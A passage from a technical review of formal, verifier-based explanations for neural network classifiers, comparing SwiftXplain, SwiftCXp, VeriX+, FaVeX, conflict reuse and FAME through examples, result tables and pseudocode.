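The first proof comes from the query that adds feature 2 to the fixed features, so the program keeps feature 2 and frees features 3, 4 and 5. In the second round, it fixes only feature 2 and gets a counterexample, so feature 1 also has to stay. The result is {1, 2} after two rounds and six queries. The deletion loop needs five queries but has to run them one after another.

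For an image of 784 pixels, each of 60 processors gets a chunk of 13 pixels, and a second round determines which of the 13 to keep. Each kept pixel can therefore take two rounds, so an explanation with 200 pixels could take up to 400 rounds. Going from 30 processors to 60 doesn't help while the list of candidates is long, because 30 processors also need two rounds per kept pixel.

SwiftXplain therefore has a second procedure that can keep many features in one round. Each processor frees a different candidate and leaves all the others fixed. If every query returns a counterexample, all the tested features are necessary, and the program keeps them. If some queries end in a proof, the program frees only one of the features tested by those queries, since two features that are safe to free separately may not be safe to free together. In the rule list, freeing feature 1 or feature 3 alone can't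 change the prediction, but freeing both can. In the experiments, SwiftXplain switches to this procedure once the candidates make up less than 75% of all features.

An undecided query is often harmless in the main search, because an answer from another processor may make it irrelevant. It matters only if it falls between the longest stretch with a counterexample and the shortest one with a proof. In that case, the program may keep an unnecessary feature if it counts the query as a counterexample. In the second procedure, other answers can't make an undecided query irrelevant, because each query concerns a different feature. If the whole run ends early, the kept features and the remaining candidates still form a sufficient set.

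### Sixty processor cores against two

Izza and colleagues explained 25 random images for each of six networks, three for handwritten digits and three for traffic signs from ten classes. They used MN-BaB, a complete branch-and-bound verifier. They also tried Marabou, but it did not scale to the larger networks. The program sorted the pixels by how sensitive the network is to each one. This measure was faster to compute than LIME and often led to smaller explanations. The time limit was four hours per image. The deletion loop ran on two cores and SwiftXplain on 60. Times, rounds and sizes in the table are averages.

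| Network | Pixels | Deletion loop, seconds | SwiftXplain, seconds | SwiftXplain, rounds | SwiftXplain, pixels in explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, fully connected | 1,024 | 63.1 | 12.2 | 54 | 447 |
| Signs, small convolutional | 1,024 | 65.1 | 16.2 | 74 | 313 |
| Signs, convolutional | 1,024 | timeout | 4,449.4 | 45 | 174 |
| Digits, small fully connected | 784 | 220.4 | 85.1 | 111 | 180 |
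| Digits, fully connected | 784 | 150.6 | 136.8 | 183 | 229 |
| Digits, small convolutional | 784 | timeout | 5,132.8 | 52 | 116 |

SwiftXplain's clearest gain came on the two networks with slow queries. It finished all 50 of their images, averaging 74 minutes for the signs and 86 for the digits, while the deletion loop finished none within four hours. To meet that limit, the deletion loop needed to average at most 14 seconds per query on the signs and 18 on the digits. An interrupted deletion loop still leaves a sufficient set, but the comparison counts only finished explanations.

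On the other four networks, SwiftXplain was 1.1 to 5.2 times as fast but used 30 times as many cores, so it reserved 6 to 27 times as much processor time per explanation. One reason is that a round took about three to four times as long as a single query of the deletion loop, because the program has to wait for the slowest query it still needs. Another is that the second procedure often failed. On the larger fully connected network for digits, it kept a whole batch of pixels in only 11.5% of its attempts, compared with 77.4% on the fully connected network for signs. After each failure, the program freed just one pixel.

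All the parallel runs used 60 cores, so the results don't show how speed depends on the number of cores. Izza and colleagues leave that measurement to future work. The verifier used only one core per query. A deletion loop whose verifier could use all 60 would be a stronger baseline.

The explanations contained between 15% and 44% of the pixels. In the 2019 experiments, explanations for digits contained 64%, but a freed pixel could take any value. The radius for digits ranged from 0.003 to 0.15, depending on the network. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary image file are about 0.004 apart, so a freed pixel can't reach the next grey level at the smallest radius. A short explanation may then mean little, as with the smallest balls around words.

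### Contrastive explanations within the ball

The follow-up reverses the roles of proofs and counterexamples. Its program, SwiftCXp, first runs a query that lets every pixel change, and stops if the verifier proves the prediction safe. Otherwise it looks for a minimal set of pixels that can still flip the prediction. Each processor lets a different stretch of candidate pixels change, and the program searches for the shortest stretch that yields a counterexample.

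The first counterexample can also shorten the search, because the program can fix every pixel that the counterexample leaves unchanged. This left between 49% and 72% of the pixels to examine on digits, but 99% on traffic signs, where the verifier's counterexample changed nearly every pixel.

*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* compares SwiftCXp on 30 processors with a binary search that runs one query at a time, again with four hours per image:

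| Network | ε | Binary search, timeouts | Binary search, seconds | SwiftCXp, seconds | SwiftCXp, pixels in explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, fully connected | 0.15 | 100% | – | 68.4 | 216 |
| Signs, small convolutional | 0.008 | 100% | – | 17.9 | 130 |
| Digits, small fully connected | 0.08 | 35% | 75.1 | 91.3 | 66 |
| Digits, fully connected | 0.08 | 20% | 610.7 | 588.1 | 186 |
| Digits, convolutional | 0.15 | 100% | – | 932.8 | 572 |

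SwiftCXp finished every image, but it was hardly faster than binary search on the images that both finished. The averages for binary search exclude its timeouts, which makes it look better than it was. However, binary search is a weak baseline when explanations are large. It made 1,235 queries on the fully connected network for digits, whereas a one-by-one search would make at most 784.

The timeouts on the small convolutional network seem odd because SwiftCXp needed only 18 seconds there. A few very slow queries may have caused them. A sequential search has to wait for each answer, whereas a parallel one can cancel a stuck query once another processor's result makes it irrelevant.

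These contrastive explanations are far larger than those of the boosted trees, which had one to four features on average. When each pixel could change only slightly, the program had to alter 572 of 784 pixels to change the convolutional network's classification of a digit, and no smaller subset of those pixels was enough.

### Listing both kinds

Izza and colleagues describe how to enumerate explanations within distance ε but report no enumeration runs. The follow-up provides a program that does this with a variant of the loop for boosted trees. A solver for true-or-false formulas proposes any division of the pixels into fixed and free ones that earlier results don't rule out. If the free pixels can flip the prediction, the program shrinks them to a contrastive explanation, as before. If they can't, the program shrinks the fixed pixels to a minimal explanation, since some of them may be superfluous.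 If the program stops early, every entry on the two lists is still correct, provided the verifier decided all its queries.

A proposal may fix hundreds of pixels, while the candidates in the boosted-tree loop fix as few as possible, so the first test can be much easier. The harder queries come later, when the program shrinks a sufficient set.

The same paper describes a search for the smallest contrastive explanation. The search mirrors the implicit hitting set loop by testing a smallest set that hits all the minimal explanations found so far. The experiments don't include this search.

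The paper gives partial lists for two networks, with 100 contrastive explanations per image. Computing each list took an average of 253 seconds for the small convolutional network that classifies signs and 7,133 seconds (about two hours) for the fully connected network that classifies digits. The paper reports no complete list and no list of minimal explanations.

Duality shows that such lists probably cover only a small fraction of all explanations. As shown earlier, for each feature of a minimal explanation S, some contrastive explanation shares only that feature with S. These contrastive explanations are all different, so there are at least as many of them as S has features. SwiftXplain's explanations for the two networks had 313 and 229 pixels on average. If the radii were similar, a typical image had at least that many contrastive explanations, and possibly vastly more. Likewise, an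 image with a contrastive explanation of 572 pixels has at least 572 minimal explanations.

### Feature scores from a partial list

The follow-up uses its lists to score pixels by formal feature attribution, but it counts contrastive explanations instead of minimal ones, which can change the scores. In the three-feature classifier at ε = 0.45, feature 1 is in both contrastive explanations and scores 1, while features 2 and 3 each score 0.5. Counting minimal explanations gives all three features a score of 0.5.

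For one traffic sign, 100 explanations averaged 59 pixels each and together used only 160 of the image's 1,024 pixels. A hundred random sets of that size would cover almost the whole image. The paper takes this overlap as a sign that the scores from these explanations identify a small group of relevant pixels.

Some of this overlap may come from the way the program searches. It shrinks sets in an order based on pixel sensitivity, so when it could drop any of several pixels, it tends to drop the same ones. The earlier classifier with ten pairs of features and 1,024 contrastive explanations shows how strong the effect can be. Each explanation contains one feature from every pair, so every feature has a true score of 0.5. If a program lists only 100 explanations and varies the last pairs first, the features from the first three pairs never change, because the last seven pairs allow 128 combinations.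 In each of those first three pairs, one feature scores 1 and the other 0.

Repeating the enumeration with the pixels in a different order would show how much the scores depend on the order. Even a random order would not make the list a uniform sample, because some explanations are easier to reach than others.

A time limit distorts the scores further. The explanations that the verifier can confirm quickly are listed first, and those that need hard proofs may never be listed. A timeout can also leave unnecessary pixels in a set, which raises their scores even though they may not belong to any true explanation.

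A user can't tell how far a score is off without knowing how many explanations are missing. Suppose an image has 400 contrastive explanations, and a pixel occurs in 50 of the 100 that were listed. Its score is 0.5, but its true score could be from 0.125, if none of the missing explanations contain it, to 0.875, if all of them do.

A partial list shows whether a pixel's score is above zero more reliably than it shows the size of the score, because a pixel in one confirmed contrastive explanation also belongs to at least one minimal explanation, however many others are missing. A partial list can therefore prove that a pixel matters, but only a complete list can prove that a pixel with a score of zero does not.

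## Explanations that record which queries timed out

The deletion loop keeps a feature fixed after either a counterexample or a timeout, and the explanation it returns doesn't show which one occurred. On a large network, every feature in the explanation may be there because of a timeout. De Palma and colleagues built a program, FaVeX, that records the outcome for each feature and can leave a feature free after a timeout. They compare it with VeriX+, a program that speeds up the deletion loop but doesn't change how it handles timeouts.

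### VeriX+: ordering and grouping the features

In *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to improve VeriX, which runs the deletion loop one pixel at a time. VeriX ranks the pixels by how much the network's confidence changes when each one is set to black or inverted, then tries to free the least sensitive pixels first. *VeriX* (2022) compared this ranking with 100 random orders on each of ten digit images, and the ranking almost always led to a smaller explanation.

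Inverting a pixel usually changes it by much more than ε, so VeriX+ ranks pixels by the effect of changes within ε. For each pixel, it lets only that pixel vary by up to ε and computes a quick lower bound on the score of the predicted class. The pixels with the highest bounds come first, because changing them lowers the score least.

VeriX+ also tests pixels in groups. It splits the ordered list in half and queries the verifier with the whole first half free. A proof frees all of those pixels at once. Otherwise the program splits that half again, and it later treats the other half in the same way. On the rule list with five features, in order from 1 to 5, it makes these queries:

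| Query | Features freed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | counterexample |
| 2 | 1, 2 | proved |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | counterexample |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4 | proved |
| 5 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | proved |

The result is {3}, the same explanation that the deletion loop finds in this order. Query 3 repeats query 1. The published pseudocode repeats a query whenever a group fails and its first half is then found to be safe, because adding the second half restores the original group. If the original query timed out, the program may wait for the full time limit twice.

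Grouping helps most when long runs of pixels are irrelevant, and two queries are enough if no pixel has to stay in the explanation. When every pixel has to stay, the recurrence that Wu and colleagues prove gives 1,295 queries for a 784-pixel image, 65% more than testing each pixel once.

VeriX+ also saves time by checking the competing class with the highest score first. To prove a prediction safe, it must rule out every competing class, but if the first one can win, the program can skip the rest. This change alone cut running time by 9% to 36% on the image networks.

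The table compares VeriX with VeriX+ on the first 100 test images of each dataset, excluding images on which no change within ε alters the prediction. The radius ε was 5% of the pixel range for digits and 1% for traffic signs and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Both programs used Marabou as the verifier.

| Network | VeriX, pixels | VeriX, seconds | VeriX+, pixels | VeriX+, seconds |
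|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 187 | 92 | 180 | 28 |
| Digits, convolutional | 106 | 439 | 101 | 42 |
| Signs, fully connected | 529 | 615 | 334 | 150 |
| Signs, convolutional | 569 | 1,898 | 356 | 251 |
| Photographs, fully connected | 589 | 438 | 466 | 239 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 665 | 1,617 | 554 | 371 |

VeriX+ was 2 to 10 times as fast. The new order shortened explanations by 37% on traffic signs but by only 4% to 5% on digits. The 2024 version of *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* speculates that the digit explanations were already close to the smallest possible, but it does not compute any smallest explanations to check.

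Wu and colleagues also offer a variant based on QuickXplain, an algorithm from constraint solving. When the first half of a group fails, it tests the second half before splitting either, so it can free a safe second half early. With VeriX's ranking, the variant shortened the explanations of the fully connected sign network from 529 to 485 pixels. With the new ranking, it barely shortened them and took 31% longer.

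With the new ranking, the variant needed far fewer queries than the search that Izza and colleagues describe, which returns to the start of the list after each pixel it keeps. On the fully connected sign network, the variant averaged 511 queries and 140 seconds, while the other search averaged 3,826 queries and 1,021 seconds. This comparison does not cover SwiftXplain on 60 cores, because Wu and colleagues leave parallel queries to future work.

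They also explained two transformers. One steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images, and its explanations shrank from 150 to 91 pixels. The other classifies film reviews of more than 500 tokens, and its explanations shrank from 20 to 15 tokens. The review figures exclude explanations of 50 tokens or more, so they describe the easier cases.

### Undecided queries in VeriX+

In VeriX+, the procedure that checks a set of features returns "false" both when the solver finds a counterexample and when it answers "unknown". The program then keeps the feature, or splits the group, without recording which answer the solver gave. Wu and colleagues call the resulting explanations optimal, meaning minimal, but they are guaranteed to be minimal only if the solver decides every query. According to De Palma and colleagues, earlier programs could compute minimal explanations only for networks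 with 20 to 60 ReLUs.

Wu and colleagues propose using a large explanation as a warning that a prediction may be wrong. For a fully connected digit network, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones. Size also helped to tell digits from other kinds of images. But a timeout adds a pixel to the explanation just as a counterexample does. Without a record of the timeouts, a reader cannot tell whether an explanation is large because the network is easy to fool on that image or because many queries timed out.

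### Nine features, two ways to handle a timeout

De Palma and colleagues illustrate their alternative on the nine-feature breast cancer network, where each freed feature can move by up to 0.6. The network has only four hidden units, and so at most 16 combinations of signs, which means a complete verifier would settle every query almost immediately. The example includes timeouts only to show how the two methods differ.

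Both methods begin by proving that features 1 to 5 can be free together. After that:

| Feature tested | Standard loop: features freed | Outcome | New method: features freed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1–5, 6 | counterexample | 1–5, 6 | counterexample |
| 7 | 1–5, 7 | timeout | 1–5, 7 | timeout |
| 8 | 1–5, 8 | proved | 1–5, 7, 8 | counterexample |
| 9 | 1–5, 8, 9 | timeout | 1–5, 7, 9 | counterexample |

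The standard loop returns {6, 7, 9}. The new method leaves feature 7 free after the timeout. This enlarges the next two perturbation sets, and the verifier finds a counterexample in each. The method returns {6, 7, 8, 9} and splits it into features with a counterexample (6, 8 and 9) and unknown features (7). De Palma and colleagues regard features 6, 8 and 9 as more important to the prediction than feature 7.

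### The definition

A *verifier-optimal explanation* divides the features into three groups. Call them R (proved), C (with a counterexample) and U (unknown). The explanation is C ∪ U, and the division has to meet three conditions:

1. The verifier proves the prediction safe on B(R), and it cannot do so after adding any single feature from C or U to R.
2. The verifier leaves the query on B(R ∪ U) undecided.
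3. For each feature i in C, the verifier finds a counterexample in B(R ∪ U ∪ {i}).

Condition 1 makes C ∪ U a sufficient set, so the basic guarantee is the same as for the standard loop. If the verifier decides every query, U is empty and C is an ordinary minimal explanation. Otherwise the result depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network.

De Palma and colleagues state a theorem that FaVeX always returns a set that meets this definition, but their example contradicts it. In that example, FaVeX ends with R = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and puts feature 8 in C. The standard run had already shown that the verifier can prove {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8} safe, so condition 1 fails. After a timeout, FaVeX tests each feature only together with the unknown ones, so it never checks whether the verifier could have freed that feature without them.

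The algorithm can also leave a feature in U after the verifier has proved that it can be freed. Suppose feature 7 is in U, and a later query that frees features 1 to 5, 7 and 8 ends in a proof. That proof covers both 7 and 8, so both could move to R, but the published algorithm moves only feature 8.

### How FaVeX spends its time

FaVeX can compute either kind of explanation. For the new kind, with a limit of T seconds per query, it works roughly as follows:

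```
R, C, U ← empty sets
groups ← list with one group: all features, in the chosen order
while groups is not empty:
    take the next group G out of groups
    if G has several features and no single feature has failed yet:
        query the verifier on B(R ∪ U ∪ G), with limit T/10
        if proved: add G to R
        otherwise: put both halves of G into groups
    otherwise, for each feature i in G:
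        query the verifier on B(R ∪ U ∪ {i}), with limit T
        if proved: add i to R
        if counterexample: add i to C
        if undecided: add i to U
```

For a standard explanation, it leaves U out of the queries, so an undecided feature stays fixed.

A group query gets only a tenth of the time limit because a failure there doesn't decide any feature's label. The program splits the group and tries again. With T = 60, a group query that times out takes six seconds. Reducing 784 pixels to one takes about ten halvings, so timeouts along the way add about a minute. A single-feature query gets the full limit because a failure there fixes that feature's label permanently.

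Once a single feature fails, FaVeX stops testing features in groups. The features most likely to be safe are tested first, so few long runs of safe features remain after the first failure. VeriX+ would keep testing groups, most of which would fail.

FaVeX orders features slightly differently from VeriX+. It ranks them by a lower bound on the margin, while VeriX+ uses a bound on the predicted class's score alone. Suppose the predicted class scores 5 and its closest rival scores 3. Changing pixel A can lower both scores by 1 together, and changing pixel B can raise the rival's score to 4.8. With exact bounds, VeriX+ would try to free B first because the predicted class's score stays at 5. FaVeX would try A first because the margin stays at 2, while changing B can cut it to 0.2.

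In practice, the FaVeX and VeriX+ rankings gave similar results. On a small network for photographs, the best FaVeX ranking led to explanations of 204 pixels, compared with 223 for VeriX+. On a digit network of the same design, VeriX+ did better, with 77 pixels against 83, and a tighter method of computing the bounds worsened the FaVeX result to 102. The older VeriX ranking did much worse on traffic signs, with 852 pixels against fewer than 290 for all the others.

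### Reusing splits and near misses

Consecutive queries differ by only one or a few features, and FaVeX reuses work from one query in the next. One technique concerns branch and bound. In the nine-feature example, the verifier settles a query by splitting on hidden unit 13 and then, in one of the two halves, on hidden unit 11. This leaves three subproblems:

- unit 13 has a pre-activation of 0 or more
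- unit 13 is negative and unit 11 is 0 or more
- both are negative

FaVeX stores this list and starts the next query from the three subproblems. It must compute new bounds for each, because the perturbation set has grown, but it skips the two larger problems, whose bounds were too loose to settle them. This is safe because the three subproblems cover every possible input, whichever features are free. De Palma and colleagues simplified the idea from IVAN, a method for verifying slightly modified versions of one network.

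If the list grows too long, the next query starts with thousands of subproblems that may be unnecessary, so FaVeX discards lists above a chosen length. When it tests single features, it also discards the list after a timeout, because the same splits would probably lead to another timeout.

The other technique speeds up the search for counterexamples. A failed attack yields the input that came closest to changing the prediction. When FaVeX tests the next feature, it fixes the already free features at their values from that input and varies only the new feature. It runs 128 short gradient attacks in parallel, starting from both ends of the feature's range and from random points between them. FaVeX tries this restricted attack only after an ordinary attack on all the free features has failed. Bassan and Katz use a similar shortcut, but they start from a true counterexample and use a verifier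 to search for the new value.

### Results on small networks

De Palma and colleagues tested FaVeX on four network designs. Two are fully connected, with 20 and 100 ReLUs. The other two, CNN-3 and CNN-7, are convolutional, with about 24,600 and 230,000 ReLUs. The convolutional counts are for 32-by-32-pixel images, so the versions for digits, which are 28 by 28, probably have somewhat fewer. All the programs used OVAL, a branch-and-bound verifier from the University of Oxford, on one graphics card.

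On the small networks, they computed standard explanations for 100 images per test. The table gives average seconds per image.

| Network and images | One by one | Binary search | FaVeX | FaVeX speed-up over binary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ReLUs, digits | 183 | 65 | 21 | 3.1 |
| 20 ReLUs, signs | 518 | 345 | 26 | 13.2 |
| 100 ReLUs, digits | 243 | 146 | 48 | 3.0 |
| 100 ReLUs, signs | 688 | 477 | 30 | 15.6 |
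| 100 ReLUs, photographs | 468 | 198 | 14 | 14.2 |

Binary search here refers to the grouping method of VeriX+, which De Palma and colleagues reimplemented with OVAL to keep the verifier the same. The explanations were practically the same size with every method, so the speedup did not reduce their quality.

On the sign network with 100 ReLUs, reusing splits cut the time from 477 to 275 seconds. Adding the restricted attack cut it to 55 seconds, and switching to single features after the first failure cut it to 30. The attack saves so much time because finding a counterexample ends a query before branch and bound begins. The gain was smaller on digits, probably because the explanations had only 71 to 83 pixels, so fewer queries ended in a counterexample.

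### Results on large networks

The new definition makes a difference on the large networks. De Palma and colleagues used FaVeX to compute both kinds of explanation, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. The samples are very small, with ten images per test on CNN-3 and three on CNN-7. Sizes are in pixels.

| Network and images | Definition | Explanation | With counterexample | Unknown | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
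| CNN-3, digits | standard | 248 | 0 | 248 | 2,690 |
| CNN-3, digits | new | 255 | 160 | 94 | 613 |
| CNN-3, photographs | standard | 461 | 0 | 461 | 8,984 |
| CNN-3, photographs | new | 462 | 210 | 252 | 1,151 |
| CNN-7, digits | standard | 452 | 0 | 452 | 14,318 |
| CNN-7, digits | new | 457 | 207 | 249 | 4,447 |
| CNN-7, photographs | standard | 731 | 0 | 731 | 25,487 |
| CNN-7, photographs | new | 733 | 467 | 266 | 6,533 |

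With the standard definition, the verifier found no counterexample for any of the 26 images. Every pixel in those explanations is there because of an undecided query, so none has been shown to be necessary. On CNN-7, computing such an explanation took almost four hours per digit and seven hours per photograph.

The new definition was three to eight times as fast and produced counterexamples for 45% to 64% of the pixels in the explanation. Leaving undecided pixels free enlarges the perturbation set until counterexamples become easy to find, and each counterexample ends its query early. The explanations grew by less than 3%, but they were already large, at 457 pixels (58% of the image) for digits and 733 pixels (72%) for photographs.

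These networks are also easier to verify than most networks of their size. De Palma and colleagues took CNN-7 from earlier work on training networks for provable robustness and trained CNN-3 the same way. The time per image still exceeds an hour on CNN-7, and they name this as a limit on practical use.

The next table compares the three ways of choosing queries, all with the new definition.

| Network and images | One by one, seconds | Binary search, seconds | FaVeX, seconds | Counterexamples, one by one | Counterexamples, FaVeX |
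|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, digits | 1,165 | 1,027 | 613 | 129 | 160 |
| CNN-3, photographs | 1,288 | 1,367 | 1,151 | 209 | 210 |
| CNN-7, digits | 7,980 | 9,165 | 4,447 | 142 | 207 |
| CNN-7, photographs | 6,869 | 8,284 | 6,533 | 464 | 467 |

Binary search did worse than one-by-one processing in three of the four tests. It did better only on CNN-3 with digits, where the explanations covered a third of the image. In the other tests they covered 45% to 72%, so most groups contained at least one pixel that the verifier could not free, and the queries on those groups were wasted.

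FaVeX was the fastest in every test, but on photographs it led by only 5% on CNN-7 and 11% on CNN-3. With three images, a lead of 5% could easily be chance. Reusing splits brought almost no benefit on these networks. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the number of ReLUs, which makes a split that helped with one query unlikely to help with the next.

### Why queries end undecided before the limit

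Each undecided pixel in the standard explanations had its own query with a limit of 60 seconds, but the running times are too short for all of these queries to have reached it. At 60 seconds each, the 452 pixels of an average digit explanation on CNN-7 would have taken seven and a half hours, while the whole run took four hours.

The total time divided by the number of undecided pixels gives an upper limit on the average time per query, and the total time divided by 60 seconds gives the largest number of queries that could have run for the full minute.

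| Network and images | Undecided pixels | Seconds per undecided pixel, at most | Share of undecided queries that ran for 60 seconds, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, digits | 248 | 11 | 18% |
| CNN-3, photographs | 461 | 19 | 32% |
| CNN-7, digits | 452 | 32 | 53% |
| CNN-7, photographs | 731 | 35 | 58% |

On CNN-3 with digits, at least 82% of the undecided queries stopped early. The six-second limit for groups can't be the reason, because the algorithm gives each individual feature the full time limit before recording an outcome.

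The best lead is *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), which supplied CNN-7. It also uses a verifier based on OVAL, and it describes runs that could end well before their 1,800-second limit if a timeout seemed likely. This resembles the method of Kaulen and colleagues, who trained models to predict timeouts. If FaVeX inherited such a rule, that would explain the short averages.

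The MNIST results don't fit the early-stopping explanation. The 2023 paper exempted MNIST from early stopping, yet FaVeX's shortest averages are on MNIST digits. De Palma and colleagues may have changed the setting, or another limit may have ended the queries. They describe the limit as fixed, and neither they nor OVAL's project page mentions early stopping. It remains the likeliest explanation, but only the settings used in the runs could confirm it.

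The meaning of the label "unknown" depends on why the verifier stopped. If it stopped on a query because it predicted a timeout, the label records that prediction, and a longer time limit might not change it.

### What a counterexample proves about its feature

In the standard loop, a feature with a counterexample belongs to every minimal explanation inside the returned set. The new method does not guarantee this, because the counterexample may depend on changes to the unknown features.

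The nine-feature example shows the problem. The new method places feature 8 in the more important group and feature 7 in the less important one. However, the standard run proved that {6, 7, 9} is sufficient, so feature 8 is dispensable, while feature 7 cannot be dropped from that set. The verifier had proved the prediction safe with features 1 to 5 and 8 free, so the counterexample for feature 8 must also change feature 7, which shows that {6, 9} is not sufficient.

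A counterexample found while testing a feature may not change that feature. Suppose FaVeX tests the features of the rule list in order from 1 to 5, and the verifier proves that features 1 and 2 can be free but times out on feature 3. Feature 3 becomes unknown and stays free. When FaVeX tests feature 4, the verifier finds the input (0, 1, 0, 1, 1), which the rule list classifies as plus. This input changes only features 1 and 3, but FaVeX adds feature 4 to C. It then adds feature 5 to C because of the same input. The result ranks features 4 and 5, which no rule uses, above feature 3, which is a minimal explanation by itself. After the same timeout, the standard loop would return {3}.

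This can happen because condition 2 requires only that the query on B(R ∪ U) is undecided. That set may already contain a counterexample that the verifier missed. If so, the counterexample can be attributed to any later feature.

The program could catch the simplest cases by resetting the new feature in each counterexample to its original value and running the network once. If the prediction is still different, the counterexample doesn't need that feature. The restricted attack already does part of this check. It changes only the new feature, so if its starting point still gets the original prediction, any counterexample it finds depends on that feature, whereas one from the ordinary attack may not. A feature that passes the check can still be dispensable, as feature 8 may be, because fixing one of the unknown features could make the feature safe to free.

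By duality, the counterexample for each feature i in C proves that every minimal explanation inside C ∪ U contains i or at least one unknown feature. On CNN-7 with digits, there are 207 such conditions on average, but a single unknown pixel could satisfy them all. The labels alone therefore prove only that a minimal explanation inside the 457 pixels has at least one pixel. For a standard explanation, 207 counterexamples would prove that it has at least 207 pixels.

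The division between the two groups also changes with settings unrelated to the network's decision. On CNN-3 with photographs, two ways of ranking the pixels gave explanations of nearly equal size, 462 and 466 pixels, but one had 210 counterexamples and the other 251. On CNN-7 with digits, raising the number of stored subproblems from 25 to 500 lowered the average number of counterexamples from 207 to 186. De Palma and colleagues note the effect of the ranking.

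They argue for the two groups on the grounds that the standard method gives the user even less information. On the large networks, it returns hundreds of pixels with no distinction among them and no example of a changed prediction, whereas the new method supplies inputs that the network classifies differently. The program found no counterexample when it tested an unknown pixel, while each pixel in C completed one in combination with the unknowns. They take this as a sign that the pixels in C are decisive. For the fifth MNIST test image, the standard explanation covers much of the picture, but the pixels in C form a small area that, in their view, suggests a recognisable change from one digit to another.

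The inputs are useful evidence regardless of the ranking, because each one proves that a particular change alters the prediction. Only a few pictures support the ranking itself. A stronger test would use the small networks, where the verifier can decide nearly every query. One could shorten the time limit until many queries time out, compute the two groups, and then use the full limit to check how many pixels from each group belong to a minimal explanation. De Palma and colleagues report no such comparison.

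## Asking fewer queries or cheaper ones

On the largest networks that De Palma and colleagues tested, every pixel in a standard explanation was there because of an undecided query. A program can spend less time on such queries by reusing work from earlier ones, which leaves the guarantees unchanged. It can also replace the solver with a quick calculation, but then the explanation is no longer proven minimal. Other programs explain only networks with a simpler structure, which makes them less general, or check a list of inputs instead of a continuous region, so the guarantee covers only the listed inputs.

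### Conflicts that carry over to the next query

When branch and bound clears a subproblem, it shows that no counterexample in the perturbation set has a particular combination of ReLU signs. Elsaleh and colleagues call such a combination a *conflict*. Verifiers normally discard conflicts when a query ends, but Elsaleh and colleagues modified Marabou to store them and reuse them in later queries about the same network.

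A conflict stays valid if the new perturbation set lies inside the old one. If no input in the larger set has the conflict's signs and changes the prediction, no input in the smaller set does either. Fixing more features shrinks the perturbation set, so conflicts stay valid, but freeing features can invalidate them by adding a counterexample with those signs.

A verifier that keeps old conflicts after more inputs are freed can miss a counterexample, as the earlier network with two hidden units shows. Its margin is 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), and both inputs start at 0. If ε is 1.3 and only x2 is free, the margin is 2.5 − |x2|, which is at least 1.2, so no combination of signs allows a counterexample. If x1 is also free, the input (1.3, 0) makes both pre-activations 1.3 and the margin −0.1. A verifier that kept all the conflicts from the first query would miss this counterexample,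 because the conflicts from a finished proof always cover every combination of signs. For the same reason, it would declare any larger query safe without examining it.

Whether a program can reuse conflicts therefore depends on the order of its queries. The basic deletion loop can't reuse any, because each query frees a feature that no earlier query freed. VeriX+ can reuse some because it searches over groups of features. After a counterexample or a timeout, it splits the group and frees only half of it, so the conflicts still apply to the queries in that branch. After a proof, the group stays free and the next query frees more features, so the conflicts from that proof no longer apply. FaVeX can reuse splits whether the next query frees more features or fewer, but only because it recomputes every bound.

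Storing conflicts also preserves some of the work from before a timeout. VeriX+ sometimes repeats a query that has already timed out. With stored conflicts, the second attempt can skip every combination the first one ruled out, although it may still run out of time.

During the search, a solver for true-or-false formulas compares the signs chosen so far with the stored conflicts. For example, if one conflict is "unit 1 positive, unit 2 negative" and the verifier has already set unit 1 to positive, the solver deduces that unit 2 is not negative, so the verifier does not have to split on unit 2. If the chosen signs contain a whole conflict, the verifier drops the subproblem.

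The benefit for explanations was small. Elsaleh and colleagues ran the group search on 1,000 traffic sign images with a convolutional network, letting freed features take any value. Only 70 of the images produced conflicts that a later query could use. Counterexamples are probably easy to find when pixels can change without limit, so most queries ended before the verifier had ruled anything out. On those 70 images, the average explanation shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 features (0.5%). The verifier stored 92 conflicts per image, but they led to only 2.3 deductions or dropped subproblems.

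Each run had a fixed time budget, so the experiment measured explanation size instead of speed. Reuse gave no advantage in the first 20 seconds or so, and recording the conflicts sometimes slowed the search slightly. After that, the version with reuse tended to reach smaller sets sooner.

The maximum speedup of 1.9 times comes from another task, in which a program checked properties of a spacecraft docking system. Whenever a query timed out, the program split the input region in two and tried each half, so every new query covered part of an earlier query's region. Reuse cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. A third task searched for the largest safe radius around digit images. Some queries used a larger radius than earlier ones and could not reuse their conflicts. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35 times.

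Shorter conflicts might help more because they would match more subproblems. Elsaleh and colleagues record every sign on the path to a cleared subproblem, including signs that played no part in clearing it. Removing those signs would shorten the conflicts, but finding them takes extra computation.

### Freeing many features with one bound

FAME, the program by Boumazouza and colleagues, mostly avoids branch and bound. It uses *abstract interpretation*, which puts simple limits on the network's possible outputs instead of computing them exactly. For each rival class, the program calculates a linear function that is never lower than the rival's score minus the original class's score. If none of these functions can rise above zero, the prediction is safe.

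A linear function is a sum with one term per feature, so the program can read off how much each feature could contribute. Let b_i be the value of the function for rival class i at the original input, and let c_ij be the most that feature j can add to it. The program may free all the features in a set A together if

b_i + (sum of c_ij over all j in A) ≤ 0, for every rival class i

If a verifier only gives a yes-or-no answer for each feature, the program can't justify freeing several at once, because features that are safe to free individually may not be safe to free together. The program can solve this problem by adding up the features' contributions.

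In effect, each rival class sets a budget of −b_i, and every freed feature uses part of it. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with two rivals and three features:

| Feature | Cost for rival 1 (budget 10) | Cost for rival 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

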